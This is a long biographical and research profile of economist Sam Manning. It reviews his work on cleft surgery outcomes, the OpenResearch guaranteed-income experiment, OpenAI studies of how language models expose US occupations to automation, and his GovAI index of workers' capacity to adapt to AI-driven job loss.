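# Sam Manning: career and research, from OpenResearch and OpenAI to the Centre for the Governance of AI

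## Education, early research and the OpenResearch cash study

Sam Manning is an economist who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) affects work and how policy might spread its gains. Manning is a senior research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research organization, and a non-resident senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. Earlier, Manning did research at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and worked at OpenResearch, a nonprofit lab, on a large experiment that gave cash to Americans.

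### Cleft surgery in India

Manning has an MSc in International and Development Economics from the University of San Francisco, according to GovAI's staff profile, *Sam Manning*, which gives no dates. Manning's early research was on cleft lip and palate, a gap in the upper lip or the roof of the mouth that about one child in 700 is born with. *The Impact of Cleft Lip/Palate and Surgical Intervention on Adolescent Life Outcomes* (Wydick, Zahid and colleagues, 2022) lists "Sam Manning, M.Sc." third among nine authors, as Senior Research Manager at OpenResearch. That affiliation links the author to the economist now at GovAI. Another link is a master's thesis from the same San Francisco program, *The Impact of Being Born with Cleft and Cleft Reparative Surgery* (2018), in which Evsanaa thanked Manning as a research partner on the project.

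Earlier researchers had mostly compared children who had clefts with the general population. The trouble is that maternal smoking, poor nutrition and exposure to farm chemicals make clefts more likely and may also hold children back in other ways, so the comparison blames the cleft for some of the harm that a hard childhood does. Wydick and colleagues compared each child with a sibling instead. They surveyed 276 Indian adolescents who had clefts, the nearest-age sibling of each (or a cousin from the same household, where no sibling was available), and 566 young people from other households nearby. The team measured height, weight, grip strength, memory, reading and math, and a speech therapist rated recordings of the participants' speech. The model, in outline, was:

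outcome = b₁ × severity + b₂ × surgeries received + controls + household effect

Severity is the number of operations a child needed at birth, and the household effect controls for whatever siblings share. If surgery fully repaired the damage, b₁ and b₂ would sum to zero.

Each additional cleft operation a child needed was associated with a speech score 0.35 standard deviations lower. Since the average case needed 4.53 operations, the typical loss was about 1.6 standard deviations. Academic and cognitive scores were 0.37 lower and social integration 0.32 lower. Surgery improved speech only when the first operation came by age five. That result is significant only at the 10 percent level for the overall speech index, but it is firmer for how well listeners could understand the child. The largest gains came from first operations on milder cases, which raised an index of overall well-being by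 about 0.6 standard deviations. The authors concluded that a charity that can pay for four operations does more good by giving two each to two children with milder clefts than by giving all four to one child with a severe cleft.

Only 38 of the 276 adolescents had received no surgery, which is a small group for estimating the effects of surgery. The design also assumes that, among adolescents from households in similar circumstances, chance decided who got an operation. The paper credits all nine authors, including Manning, with data collection, analysis and writing, and does not specify what each did.

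### OpenResearch and its origins

In India, the researchers could not ethically assign surgery at random, so they used siblings in place of a randomly assigned comparison group. OpenResearch could run a randomized controlled trial, which assigns people to a treatment or comparison group by chance so that researchers can attribute later differences to the treatment. The treatment was an unconditional cash transfer, which is money that people receive with no requirement on how they spend it or whether they work. A guaranteed income is a regular transfer of this kind to a chosen group, such as people on low incomes, whereas a universal basic income would go to everyone.

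The project began with a blog post, *Basic Income* (2016), in which Sam Altman offered to fund a five-year US study and invited researchers to apply to run it. Altman was then president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that invests in start-ups, and the study was to be part of its research arm, YC Research. He expected technology to go on eliminating traditional jobs while creating great wealth, and was "fairly confident" that some national form of basic income would follow. He asked whether people who received the money would play video games or make new things. Altman's follow-up that May, *Moving Forward on Basic Income* (2016), written with Elizabeth Rhodes and Matt Krisiloff, argued that if machines did replace existing jobs, they should also produce enough abundance to make a basic income affordable. Both posts refer to technology in general, but Baggott (2024), in *Eva Vivalt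 leads landmark basic income study*, names AI as the motive, citing Altman's often-stated belief that some basic income may be necessary as AI takes over people's jobs.

Rhodes, who had just finished a doctorate in social work and political science, became research director, chosen from more than 1,000 applicants. The lab planned to start with a pilot in Oakland, California, but regulatory hurdles slowed it, according to the Basic Income Earth Network's *After delay, Y Combinator Research presses on with basic income study* (2018). The lab took the name OpenResearch after Altman moved to OpenAI, according to Hinchliffe and Abrams's *Meet the woman running Sam Altman’s universal basic income study*. Altman sits on its board. According to Baggott, OpenAI contributed $24 million of the almost $40 million that participants received. United for Impact's *8-year study on guaranteed income programs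 publishes findings* attributes a similar sum to Altman and OpenAI jointly, and describes the lab as independent of both.

### The experiment and its results

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) describes the study's design. Two nonprofits enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in and around Dallas and Chicago, including some rural counties. Their household incomes in 2019 were no more than three times the federal poverty level and averaged about $29,900. Everyone started on $50 a month, and then 1,000 randomly chosen participants moved up to $1,000 a month. The payments ran for three years, from November 2020 through October 2023. The other 2,000 participants stayed on $50, which gave them some reason to keep answering surveys. This seems to have worked, since 96 percent of all participants were still responding at the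 final main survey. The researchers also used earnings data that employers reported to the two states and time diaries from a phone app.

Excluding the transfers, people who received $1,000 had incomes about $1,800 a year (5.4 percent) lower than the comparison group. They were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job and worked one to two fewer hours a week. Their partners reduced their hours by about as much. The largest share of the freed time went to leisure.

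Recipients got $1,000 a month and the comparison group got $50, a difference of $950 a month, or $11,400 a year. An $1,800 fall in other income is therefore about 16 cents per extra dollar received, and the recipient still ended the year about $9,600 ahead. The estimates for household income show a larger fall but are less certain. Participants' reports imply a drop of $4,300 a year. The authors think that people who give a single total overstate the fall, so they scaled the figure down to $3,200, using what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

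| | Recipient's own income | Household income, adjusted | Household income, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra transfer per year | $11,400 | $11,400 | $11,400 |
| Fall in other income | $1,800 | $3,200 | $4,300 |
| Lost per extra dollar | 16 cents | 28 cents | 38 cents |
| Net gain | $9,600 | $8,200 | $7,100 |

The employment estimate also depends a good deal on the data. Surveys alone give a drop of 2.3 percentage points, and employers' reports alone, which miss some contract and gig work, give 6.6. The 4.1 figure pools the two and is larger than the number used in most of the public argument, which comes from the July 2024 version. The LessWrong essay *On the UBI Paper* summarized that version as showing participation down 2 percent and individual income down at least $1,500 a year.

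The researchers found few of the benefits they had hoped might offset the lost work. Vivalt and colleagues asked 35 detailed questions about job quality and found no improvement, although cash could in principle let people hold out for a better job. They could also rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients were more interested in starting a business but did not clearly start more businesses. The study found no significant effect on education overall, though the estimates for people in their twenties tended to be positive. Well-being rose in the first year, then returned to the comparison group's level.

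Manning is not among the six authors, Eva Vivalt, Rhodes, Alexander Bartik, David Broockman, Patrick Krause and Sarah Miller, who thank Manning and five others for "invaluable support through their work at OpenResearch". The cleft paper gives the only job title for Manning there, Senior Research Manager, as of April 2022. Neither GovAI's profile nor Knight First Amendment Institute's *Sam Manning* gives dates at the lab or describes Manning's duties. Manning's later work with OpenAI also carried an OpenResearch affiliation. The findings are the authors' own and don't establish Manning's position on cash.

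### The dispute over the results

The authors describe a moderate fall in work that other productive activity does not appear to offset. Kelsey Piper, a sceptic of cash programs, reviewed this and other US research in The Argument's *Giving people money helped less than I thought it would* and argued that ending poverty requires more than cash transfers. The Argument's follow-up debate, *Mad Libs*, quotes Piper as saying that cash works best in emergencies and narrower cases such as pregnancy or escape from domestic violence.

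Jesús Gerena runs UpTogether, a nonprofit that manages guaranteed-income programs. In *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted* (2024), Gerena complained that many reporters took the study to mean that cash makes people less productive, and attributed this reading to stereotypes about the poor. Recipients spent more on food, housing and transportation, gave more help to other people and moved to better housing. Some coverage was more favorable. On the day the study was released, Bloomberg Law ran an article headlined *Sam Altman-Backed Study Bolsters Support for Basic Income* (2024).

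Vivalt and colleagues find that recipients worked 1.3 fewer hours a week, mostly because fewer of them held a job rather than because workers cut their hours. *Sam Altman's Basic Income Study*, a rebuttal from the campaign group UBI Works, is therefore misleading when it compares the lost work to an extra 15-minute break each day, although its arithmetic is right, since 1.3 hours over five working days is about 16 minutes a day. Gerena's claim that recipients pursued more interesting or meaningful work is also weak, because the difference is not statistically significant once Vivalt and colleagues correct for testing many outcomes.

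The paper itself contains better evidence for the advocates. After the payments stopped, the gaps in employment and earnings shrank and were no longer statistically significant, which would be unexpected if three years of cash had permanently detached people from work. The lost tax revenue came to only about 4 cents per dollar transferred. Vivalt and colleagues also review smaller US programs, including one that paid new mothers $333 a month, in which researchers found no effect on employment. In poorer countries, cash seems to increase work. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, reproduces the abstract of an analysis of 72 programs in low- and middle-income countries, where labor supply rose on average. Vivalt and colleagues caution that results from such countries may not apply to the United States.

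Economists whom the researchers had asked for forecasts in advance came fairly close in predicting the drop in work, but they expected better wages and more investment in education and skills than the study found. That shortfall seems to be the real disappointment, and it is harder for advocates to answer, because the hope that cash would pay for itself through better jobs rested on those gains. OpenResearch has also sometimes claimed more in its publicity than the papers support. In a 2025 press release it announced clear improvements in parenting quality, while the employment paper summarizes the same line of research as finding limited effects on children and parenting overall.

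Much of the remaining disagreement is about values. Yglesias (2025), in *What cash can and can't do*, reports a reply from some on the left that the point was to make poor people less poor, and that the cash did so. The table above shows that this is true while the payments last, but it doesn't settle whether more leisure counts as a drawback. Vivalt told Baggott that there was "no judgment" in the finding, since it reveals what people prefer, and the paper similarly notes that recipients evidently valued time away from work enough to give up earnings for it. But Vivalt also called cash an imprecise tool, because a policymaker who wants better health would probably get more from a program aimed at health.

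These findings don't settle the question Altman started with. During the study, jobs were available, wages for low-paid workers were rising quickly, and participants knew the payments would end after three years. *On the UBI Paper* judges the trial a very good test of giving people money but a weaker test of universal basic income, because it could not capture many of the long-run and economy-wide effects. The 16 cents measures how much work people give up when work is available, so it provides little evidence of how well $1,000 a month would support someone whose occupation AI had eliminated.

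## Research with OpenAI on how language models affect jobs

While the cash payments were still going out, Manning published a first paper with OpenAI researchers on how AI might change jobs. *A Research Agenda for Assessing the Economic Impacts of Code Generation Models* (Manning, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) mainly proposed ways to study the economic effects of Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote computer code. Codex was a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained to predict text. OpenAI had made it by further training an earlier model, GPT-3, on billions of lines of public code. Codex solved 28.8 percent of a set of test problems.

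Manning and Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI led the agenda as equal contributors. Their co-authors were Tyna Eloundou, also of OpenAI, Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto and Emily Eisner of the University of California, Berkeley. The title page gives OpenResearch as Manning's only affiliation.

### The 2022 agenda

The authors chose six outcomes to study. They called productivity, employment and skill development direct impacts, and competition between firms, consumer prices and economic inequality indirect ones. The indirect outcomes were no less important, but researchers usually need to know the direct effects first. To learn how Codex affects inequality, for example, they have to know whose jobs and wages it changes. The authors asked, among other things, whether coders who relied on Codex's suggestions would stop learning, and whether demand would fall for entry-level coders and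 rise for senior engineers. They put off a full study of competition because they would need several hundred firms to separate the effect of Codex from everything else that makes firms grow.

Manning and his colleagues also treated economic harm as a safety question in the agenda, which was less common. They cited an influential 2016 agenda for AI safety by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others, which focused on accidents in machine-learning systems but also included the question of how to predict and respond to the economic consequences. They thought Codex was not capable enough to cause large-scale disruption, but later models might be, and a developer would need research already under way to judge whether releasing them was safe. They were concerned about a sudden drop in the demand for labor, more frequent job changes and wider inequality. Earlier research had linked job loss to lasting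 falls in earnings, worse health and lower educational attainment among the children of people who lost work. It had also linked sharp changes in labor demand to social unrest.

This argument's effect depends on what the developer does with the results. The authors wanted economic projections to be one of many criteria for deciding if, when and how OpenAI released a system, but they named no level of expected harm that would delay or prevent a release.

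They thought OpenAI should not do the research alone. With the agenda, they invited proposals from outside social scientists and sought contact with companies already using Codex. They suggested several study designs, including assigning access to the model at random, as OpenResearch was doing with cash. OpenAI could make this possible because it controlled who got access. They gave priority to projects that were unlikely to happen without OpenAI's support and to those that outsiders were best placed to lead. They also asked for better data matching the tasks in people's jobs to what models can do. Three of them, Manning, Mishkin and Eloundou, produced such data a year later with Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania.

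### How *GPTs are GPTs* measures exposure

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, estimated how much of the work in each US occupation large language models could speed up. The title plays on two meanings of "GPT". It presents generative pre-trained transformers, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, as general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy and prompt further inventions, as printing and the steam engine did. The four authors contributed equally and appear in alphabetical order. The paper lists Manning's affiliations as OpenAI and OpenResearch but gives no job title for either.

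The researchers used O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and the tasks, skills and activities each involves. The version they used covered 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks, along with 2,087 broader work activities that several occupations can share.

AI exposure is the share of a job's tasks for which AI has relevant capabilities. Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if an LLM, or software that uses one, could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering the quality. That might make a worker more valuable or let an employer manage with fewer workers. The researchers deliberately did not distinguish between these outcomes, so their measure does not predict that a job will disappear. They called the 50 percent threshold somewhat arbitrary, but chose it because raters could apply it easily. They set it fairly high because they expected real savings to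 fall short of the estimates.

Each task got one of three labels. E0, no exposure, covers tasks that an LLM can't speed up enough, such as repairing factory equipment, and tasks that need a lot of in-person contact. E1, direct exposure, covers tasks for which a chatbot alone is enough, such as translating or editing a text. E2 covers tasks that need software in addition to the chatbot, such as a program that suggests live replies for customer service agents. Raters used a separate label, E3, for tasks that needed image capabilities, but the authors merged it into E2. The instructions described a worker of average skill and a model that could process about 2,000 words at a time and had no information from the past year.

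Both people and GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, provided ratings. The authors rated activities that were plainly physical. Contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI rated the remaining activities and a subset of the tasks. GPT-4 rated every task, using a version of the instructions that the authors had adjusted so that its ratings agreed better with a sample of human ones.

Ratings of direct exposure (E1) by people and GPT-4 matched for 80.8 percent of tasks, not much more than the roughly 75 percent expected by chance when each rates only about 15 percent of tasks as directly exposed. The figures imply that both chose E1 for only about 5 percent of tasks, roughly a third of the tasks each had picked. Agreement was much further above chance on whether a task was exposed at all, with ratings matching 82.1 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected by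 chance.

Three measures turn the labels into a score for a job. Alpha counts only direct exposure, beta also counts at half weight the tasks that need extra software, and zeta counts those tasks at full weight. The half weight reflects the further investment that new software requires.

In a hypothetical office job with ten equally weighted tasks, raters might label two tasks E1 (drafting letters and translating them, for example), four E2 and four E0.

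| Measure | Formula | The invented job | US workers with about half or more of their tasks exposed, 2023 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | E1 | 2 ÷ 10 = 20% | 3% |
| Beta | E1 + 0.5 × E2 | (2 + 2) ÷ 10 = 40% | 19% |
| Zeta | E1 + E2 | (2 + 4) ÷ 10 = 60% | 49% |

If all ten tasks took equally long, halving the time for six of them would save 30 percent of the working week, so even the 60 percent is not the share of the job that AI could take over. In some results, the authors also gave tasks labeled "core" in O\*NET twice the weight of "supplemental" ones. If the two E1 tasks here were supplemental and the other eight core, alpha would fall from 20 to 11 percent.

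### The 2023 estimates

The best-known estimates, from 2023, use beta. By that measure, about 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent were in occupations with at least half exposed. Because beta gives less weight to tasks that need extra software, the invented job falls outside the 19 percent even though six of its ten tasks are exposed.

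The results depend heavily on the choice of formula, as the last column of the table shows. Choosing a formula amounts to assuming how much useful software people will build around the models. *Science* published a shorter version of the paper, also called *GPTs are GPTs*, in 2024. According to its abstract, the share of jobs with over half their tasks affected ranges from roughly 1.8 percent for LLMs with simple interfaces to just over 46 percent when current and likely future software is included.

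Exposure tended to rise with pay. O\*NET sorts occupations into five zones by how much preparation they need. In the lowest zone, which includes dishwashers, no workers were in occupations with a beta above 50 percent. The share was 34.5 percent in the fourth zone, where a bachelor's degree is typical, and 26.5 percent in the fifth. Based on human ratings, survey researchers, writers and translators had the highest beta scores, all above 80 percent. On every measure, 34 occupations had no exposed tasks, including roofers' helpers and short-order cooks. Exposure tended to be higher in occupations that rely on writing and programming skills and lower in those that rely on science and critical thinking.

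This reversed the familiar view that automation mainly threatens routine and manual work. Eloundou and colleagues found that, with other measures held constant, their scores tended to be lower for jobs with more exposure to robots and for jobs with higher values on the widely cited automation scores that Carl Frey and Michael Osborne published in 2017.

*Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms* (Labaschin, Eloundou and colleagues, 2025), whose authors again include Manning, Mishkin and Rock, later applied the scores to companies. For each of 7,894 publicly traded US firms, the researchers averaged the occupation scores across the staff, using employee counts by occupation from the data company Revelio Labs. In the average firm, 17 percent of tasks were exposed to LLMs alone, 47 percent by the beta formula and 77 percent by zeta. Firms with more technology workers and more AI-skilled employees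 scored higher, but the gaps between these three measures were larger than the differences among firms on any one of them. The researchers took this to mean that building LLMs into a company's own systems could bring significant productivity gains.

An accountant gets the same 2023 score at every firm, so a firm's score reflects only its mix of occupations. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) measures exposure from job postings. Its occupation averages closely match the 2023 scores, but exposure within an occupation differs between senior and junior postings and changes over time.

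### How far exposure predicts change

Manning argues that exposure shows where change may come, but other factors determine what kind of change it is. Eloundou and colleagues declined to predict how fast people would adopt LLMs. Manning and Aguirre (2026) argue more sharply in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* that exposure is often, at best, a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for displacement, meaning involuntary job loss caused by AI.

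The evidence that exposure tracks real use is fairly good. Manning and Aguirre cite an estimate by Bick and colleagues that the 2023 scores correlate at roughly 0.67 with LLM adoption rates across occupations. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) found a correlation of 0.73 between the zeta scores and the use that workers in 141 occupations reported in surveys from August 2025 to May 2026, so the scores account for about half of the variation in use. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) finds that exposure strongly predicts whether someone in Europe uses generative AI at work, and the result holds with the 2023 human ratings.

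Some of this success may be easy to achieve, because the scores separate desk work from physical work. In the survey data that Dominski and colleagues used, 81 percent of computer programmers and 11 percent of housekeeping cleaners used generative AI, a gap that most people could have guessed. Distinguishing one desk job from another is harder. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) presents a newer exposure measure that has an overall correlation of about 0.91 with beta, but the correlation drops to between 0.38 and 0.43 among tasks that pass a screen for physical work. Part of the drop comes from the change in the set of tasks, but it suggests that two respectable measures can differ a good deal on office jobs even when they agree on physical jobs such as roofing.

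To study employment rather than adoption, Dominski and colleagues built their own exposure score and updated it as AI advanced from chatbots to reasoning models and agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks). From early 2023 to mid-2026, occupations whose exposure rose more did not lose jobs overall compared with similar occupations. But the number of workers under 30 in them fell by about 8 percent for each standard deviation of the rise in exposure. Unemployment among these young workers did not rise, so employers were probably hiring fewer of them rather than laying them off.

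This partly supports Manning's position, although the study does not claim to show that AI caused the decline. Change appeared where exposure had risen, in a form that a simple forecast of job losses would have missed, but it was not greatest where exposure rose most. The decline came mainly from office and customer service work, with little from technical occupations. The 2022 agenda included a question specifically about entry-level coders, but this evidence suggests they were not the main group to watch.

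The ratings have weaknesses, several of which the authors pointed out. The human raters knew LLMs well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and mostly did not know which occupation a work activity belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for example, describes both an online merchant and a casino cashier who hands over money in person. Barbers received reasonably high exposure ratings, which the authors called curious and attributed to treating all tasks as equally important. They also doubted whether a list of tasks captures an occupation, since it may leave out tacit skills, and one task often depends on another. They wrote that the analysis would be largely invalid if this approach misdescribed most work.

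GPT-4 was not a neutral check on the human raters either, because a slightly different prompt lowered its average exposure score across 750 occupations from 33 to 26 percent. The problem has grown with newer models. Yin and colleagues applied the original rubric with three of them, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and got average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6, according to *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a critique from the research arm of the AI company Cohere. The scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work.

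Lund and colleagues are more troubled by how others use the scores. Studies of other countries and later years now use these ratings of what a model could do in US occupations in early 2023, often without the original warnings. The rubric aged quickly. It describes a system that reads 2,000 words and cannot look anything up, and few people would now describe the best AI that way. On the score that Dominski and colleagues use, average exposure rose from 27 out of 100 for chatbots to 45 for agents. The exposure levels in the 2023 paper are therefore out of date and probably too low. Its ranking of occupations looks more durable, given the adoption surveys of 2025 and 2026, though less so within office work.

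In a later OpenAI report, *The AI jobs transition framework*, Richmond (2026) calls exposure alone "too blunt a measure" to predict which jobs will face disruption in the near term. Court reporters, for instance, are among the most exposed occupations on some measures, but most US jurisdictions legally require a person to certify the transcript. Alongside exposure, Richmond also considers whether the work still needs a person and how much demand grows when the work gets cheaper.

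The second matters a great deal for jobs. Suppose AI lets each bookkeeper serve 25 percent more clients. With the same exposure score, the trade would need 12 percent fewer bookkeepers if lower fees brought in 10 percent more clients, but 12 percent more bookkeepers if they brought in 40 percent more clients.

Combining these factors, Richmond puts 18 percent of US jobs at higher risk of automation in the short term. Another 24 percent may shrink as the work is reorganized around the tasks that still need people, 12 percent could grow, and 46 percent should see less immediate change. Richmond then compared the groups with data on how people use ChatGPT and found about three times as much use in the high-risk jobs as in those under less pressure. Richmond stresses that these groups are not forecasts of job losses. The new factors are also no more reliable than the original one, since GPT-5.4,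 a later OpenAI model, both judged whether each job needs a person and estimated demand.

Richmond's objection applies to anyone who treats the 19 percent as a count of threatened jobs. Manning and his co-authors did not, and the report uses their 2023 measure as its benchmark for what AI can do. But the objection shows that their narrower claim does little to help a government decide whom to support. Richmond's categories don't fully solve that problem either, because they describe jobs and not the people in them, so a 35-year-old bookkeeper with savings and a 60-year-old bookkeeper without any get the same label.

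## The move to GovAI and the study of which workers could adapt to job loss

GovAI, which began in 2016 and left Oxford University in 2021, advises governments and AI companies and trains people to work on AI policy. It hired Manning in 2023 as its first staff researcher on the automation of work, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023*.

### Why exposure scores cannot forecast job loss

In *Predicting AI's Impact on Work*, a post GovAI announced in June 2024, Manning reviewed automation evaluations, which are attempts to assess in advance how much work AI could automate and how that would affect the labor market. Reliable evaluations would give governments time to plan support before people lost their jobs. Manning concluded that researchers could not yet make reliable predictions, and thought governments might not use the extra time well.

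The two main methods were exposure scores and randomized experiments. Exposure scores cover almost every occupation but are based on descriptions of tasks rather than observations of AI doing them. Experiments that give some workers an AI tool at random are more reliable but cost more, so they cover few tasks. In one experiment, the tool cut the time for professional writing by 40 percent and raised its quality by 18 percent. In another, software developers using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, took 55.8 percent less time.

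Even perfectly accurate scores would not be forecasts of job loss. Employers may be slow to adopt a useful tool because they have to train staff, change how they work or make a large investment. If they do adopt it, the effect on jobs and pay depends on how demand responds, as in the earlier bookkeeping example. The scores also don't reflect what later AI systems will do.

A low score also doesn't make a job safe. Electric lights eliminated the work of lighting gas lamps by replacing the lamps, even though they did not make that work any faster.

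Manning suggested running larger experiments, modeling demand and testing AI directly on samples of real work. Researchers have since built tests of the last kind. Lund and colleagues describe one from 2025, the Remote Labor Index, in which AI agents acceptably completed only 2.5 percent of a sample of remote-work tasks. Manning also returned to the 2022 agenda's idea of comparing firms that have a new AI system with firms still waiting for it, which researchers could do because AI companies often release a system to some customers before others.

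### How the adaptive capacity index works

In his next large study, Manning avoided the forecasting problem by asking which workers would suffer most if they lost their jobs to AI. He wrote it with Tomás Aguirre, a research assistant at GovAI. It came out as a working paper in January 2026 and is also a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a book from the University of Chicago Press.

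Manning and Aguirre define adaptive capacity as displaced workers' ability to get through a job transition and limit the harm it does them. They scored 356 occupations, covering 95.9 percent of the US workforce, on four factors.

**Liquid wealth** is the money a household could live on during a job search, calculated as total wealth minus equity in homes, businesses and vehicles, and minus unsecured debt. Manning and his co-authors took the median for each occupation from a Census Bureau survey, the Survey of Income and Program Participation, for 2022 to 2024. They used the logarithm of that median, so a rise from $1,000 to $10,000 counts as much as one from $10,000 to $100,000. Savings seem to help mainly by protecting living standards, and the evidence that they lead to better-paid jobs is weak. In one study they cite, severance pay worth two months' earnings let people search for longer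 but didn't meaningfully raise their wages.

**Skill transferability.** The authors compared occupations using O\*NET's ratings of how important each skill and work activity is. Two occupations are similar if they need the same skills in similar proportions. An occupation's transferability is its average similarity to all occupations, with more weight on those that have many jobs and that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects to grow by 2034:

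transferability of *i* = Σ [jobs in *j* × similarity of *i* and *j* × (1 + growth of *j*)] ÷ Σ [jobs in *j* × (1 + growth of *j*)]

Suppose there were only two occupations to compare. One has 1 million jobs, a similarity of 0.9 and a projected decline of 10 percent. The other has 500,000 jobs, a similarity of 0.6 and projected growth of 20 percent. Their weights are their projected job counts, 900,000 and 600,000, which gives a transferability of 0.78. Without the projections it would be 0.80.

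To measure geographic density, the authors used 2023 data from the company Lightcast to calculate the number of workers per square mile in each metropolitan area. They then averaged the logarithm of that number over the places where an occupation's workers are. The measure reflects how many jobs of any kind are nearby, not the number of openings in the worker's own occupation. In Sweden, density was among the best predictors of how much income displaced workers lost.

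The last component is the share of workers aged 55 or over, taken from the Census Bureau's 2024 American Community Survey. A larger share lowers the score. One US study found that displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44.

To combine the four measures, Manning and Aguirre capped extreme values and converted each measure into standard deviations above or below the average. They reversed the sign for age, averaged the four with equal weights and turned the result into a percentile. A score of 75 means the average worker in an occupation has more adaptive capacity than 75 percent of US workers.

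They call an occupation vulnerable if it is in the top quarter for AI exposure and the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, with both quarters weighted by employment. They measure exposure with the 2023 beta score, and the top quarter starts at 46 percent.

| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity (out of 100) | Workers | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million | Yes |
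| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 | No |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants\* | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million | Yes |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 | No |

\*Except legal, medical and executive.

Office clerks and financial analysts have the same score on the 2023 exposure measure, but they are near opposite ends of the scale for adaptive capacity. Interpreters are far more exposed than either, but they narrowly miss the fixed cut-off for the vulnerable group.

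### Who is vulnerable, and where

Manning and Aguirre found that 26.5 million (71 percent) of the 37.1 million workers in the top quarter for exposure were in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million (16 percent) were in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. These are the vulnerable workers, and they make up 4.2 percent of the workforce in the sample. Both results are better than if exposure and adaptive capacity were unrelated, in which case about half of the most exposed workers would be above the median and a quarter would be in the bottom quarter.

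Across all 356 occupations, the correlation between exposure and adaptive capacity was 0.502. Wealth contributes most, with a 0.59 correlation with exposure, followed by density at 0.43 and transferability at 0.23. Age slightly weakens the overall correlation, because workers in exposed occupations tend to be somewhat older. Much of the correlation therefore arises because people in highly exposed office jobs often have savings and live in cities.

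The exceptions are mostly clerical workers. By the paper's figures, the vulnerable group consists of ten occupations, and general office clerks, secretaries and medical secretaries make up about 5 million of its 6.1 million workers. The other occupations include payroll clerks, insurance sales agents and tax examiners. Accountants, computer programmers and financial advisors are well paid but score only in the middle of the highly exposed occupations, because their skills are specialized or their workforces older.

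*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 86 percent of the vulnerable workers, roughly 5.2 million people, are women. Mark Muro and Shriya Methkupally of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, co-wrote this summary. The share of workers who are vulnerable is low in San Jose and Seattle and higher in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many administrative staff.

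The geographic differences are small. Vulnerable occupations make up 3.9 percent of jobs in the average metropolitan area, and in 90 percent of areas the share is between 3.1 and 5.2 percent. Even in Seattle it is 3.1 percent. Big cities have the largest numbers of vulnerable workers because they are big, so a program that served only the places with the highest shares would miss most of the workers it was meant to help.

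### How well the results hold up

The authors tried other measures of skills and age, left out density, added a measure of how routine the work is, and combined the components in different ways. The correlation stayed positive, and the vulnerable workers were still mainly clerical. An independent replication, *An Open-Data Pipeline for Measuring Occupational AI Vulnerability* (2026), replaced the Lightcast density figures with public data and found a correlation of 0.474 across 388 occupations.

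The number of vulnerable workers is much less stable than the finding that most highly exposed workers are relatively well placed to adapt, because a few large occupations lie close to the cut-off for low adaptive capacity. Moving the cut-off from the 25th percentile to the 20th would exclude office clerks and medical secretaries and reduce the total from 6.1 million to 2.3 million. Moving it to just above the 30th would add receptionists, among others, and raise the total to 7.4 million. The total also differs between published versions, and in the abstract of the book chapter, Manning and Aguirre cover 300 occupations and count 3.3 million vulnerable workers. The share of highly exposed workers with above-median adaptive capacity hardly changes, at 69 percent.

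These checks test only whether the index is consistent. To test its accuracy, researchers would have to follow people who lose their jobs and see whether those from low-scoring occupations fare worse.

The book also includes a comment on an earlier draft by Dimitris Papanikolaou of the Kellogg School of Management, *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”* (2025). Papanikolaou's main point, which Manning also makes, is that exposure is not displacement, but Papanikolaou develops it in ways that raise some problems for the index.

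The risk of job loss can also depend on how exposure is spread across a job's tasks. Automatic switching eliminated telephone operators because it took over nearly everything they did, whereas software that files an economist's expenses leaves more time for economics. Papanikolaou cites research with Hampole and others in which AI reduced employment when it affected an occupation's tasks broadly, but much less when its effects were concentrated in a few. The beta score doesn't measure this difference. A job could score 50 percent because a chatbot can help with half its tasks and AI is no use for the rest, or because every task is exposed but only with extra software. Office clerks and financial analysts could therefore face quite different risks despite their identical scores.

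In a study of US workers from 1980 to 2010, Papanikolaou and other researchers found that technologies that increased demand for an occupation still modestly reduced the earnings of workers already in it, while new entrants gained. The losses were larger for older workers and for those who earned more than their peers, probably because their pay reflected skills that were hard to use elsewhere.

This is a serious objection to the reassuring half of the results. The index measures how transferable an occupation's skills are on average, so it can miss the specialized knowledge behind a senior professional's salary. Manning and Aguirre cite mixed evidence on this. One study found that displaced workers with bachelor's degrees lost 20 percent of their wages, compared with 3 percent for people who had not finished high school, while another found smaller losses among the better educated. Many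 of the 26.5 million may still see their income fall, even if they can afford it.

Papanikolaou's smaller criticisms are that the index omits housing, the main form of saving for many households, and that its weights should ideally reflect how much each factor protects people after a job loss. The January 2026 version still leaves out home equity and weights the four components equally, defending equal weights as simple and transparent. An office clerk who owns a house may therefore be better protected than the index suggests.

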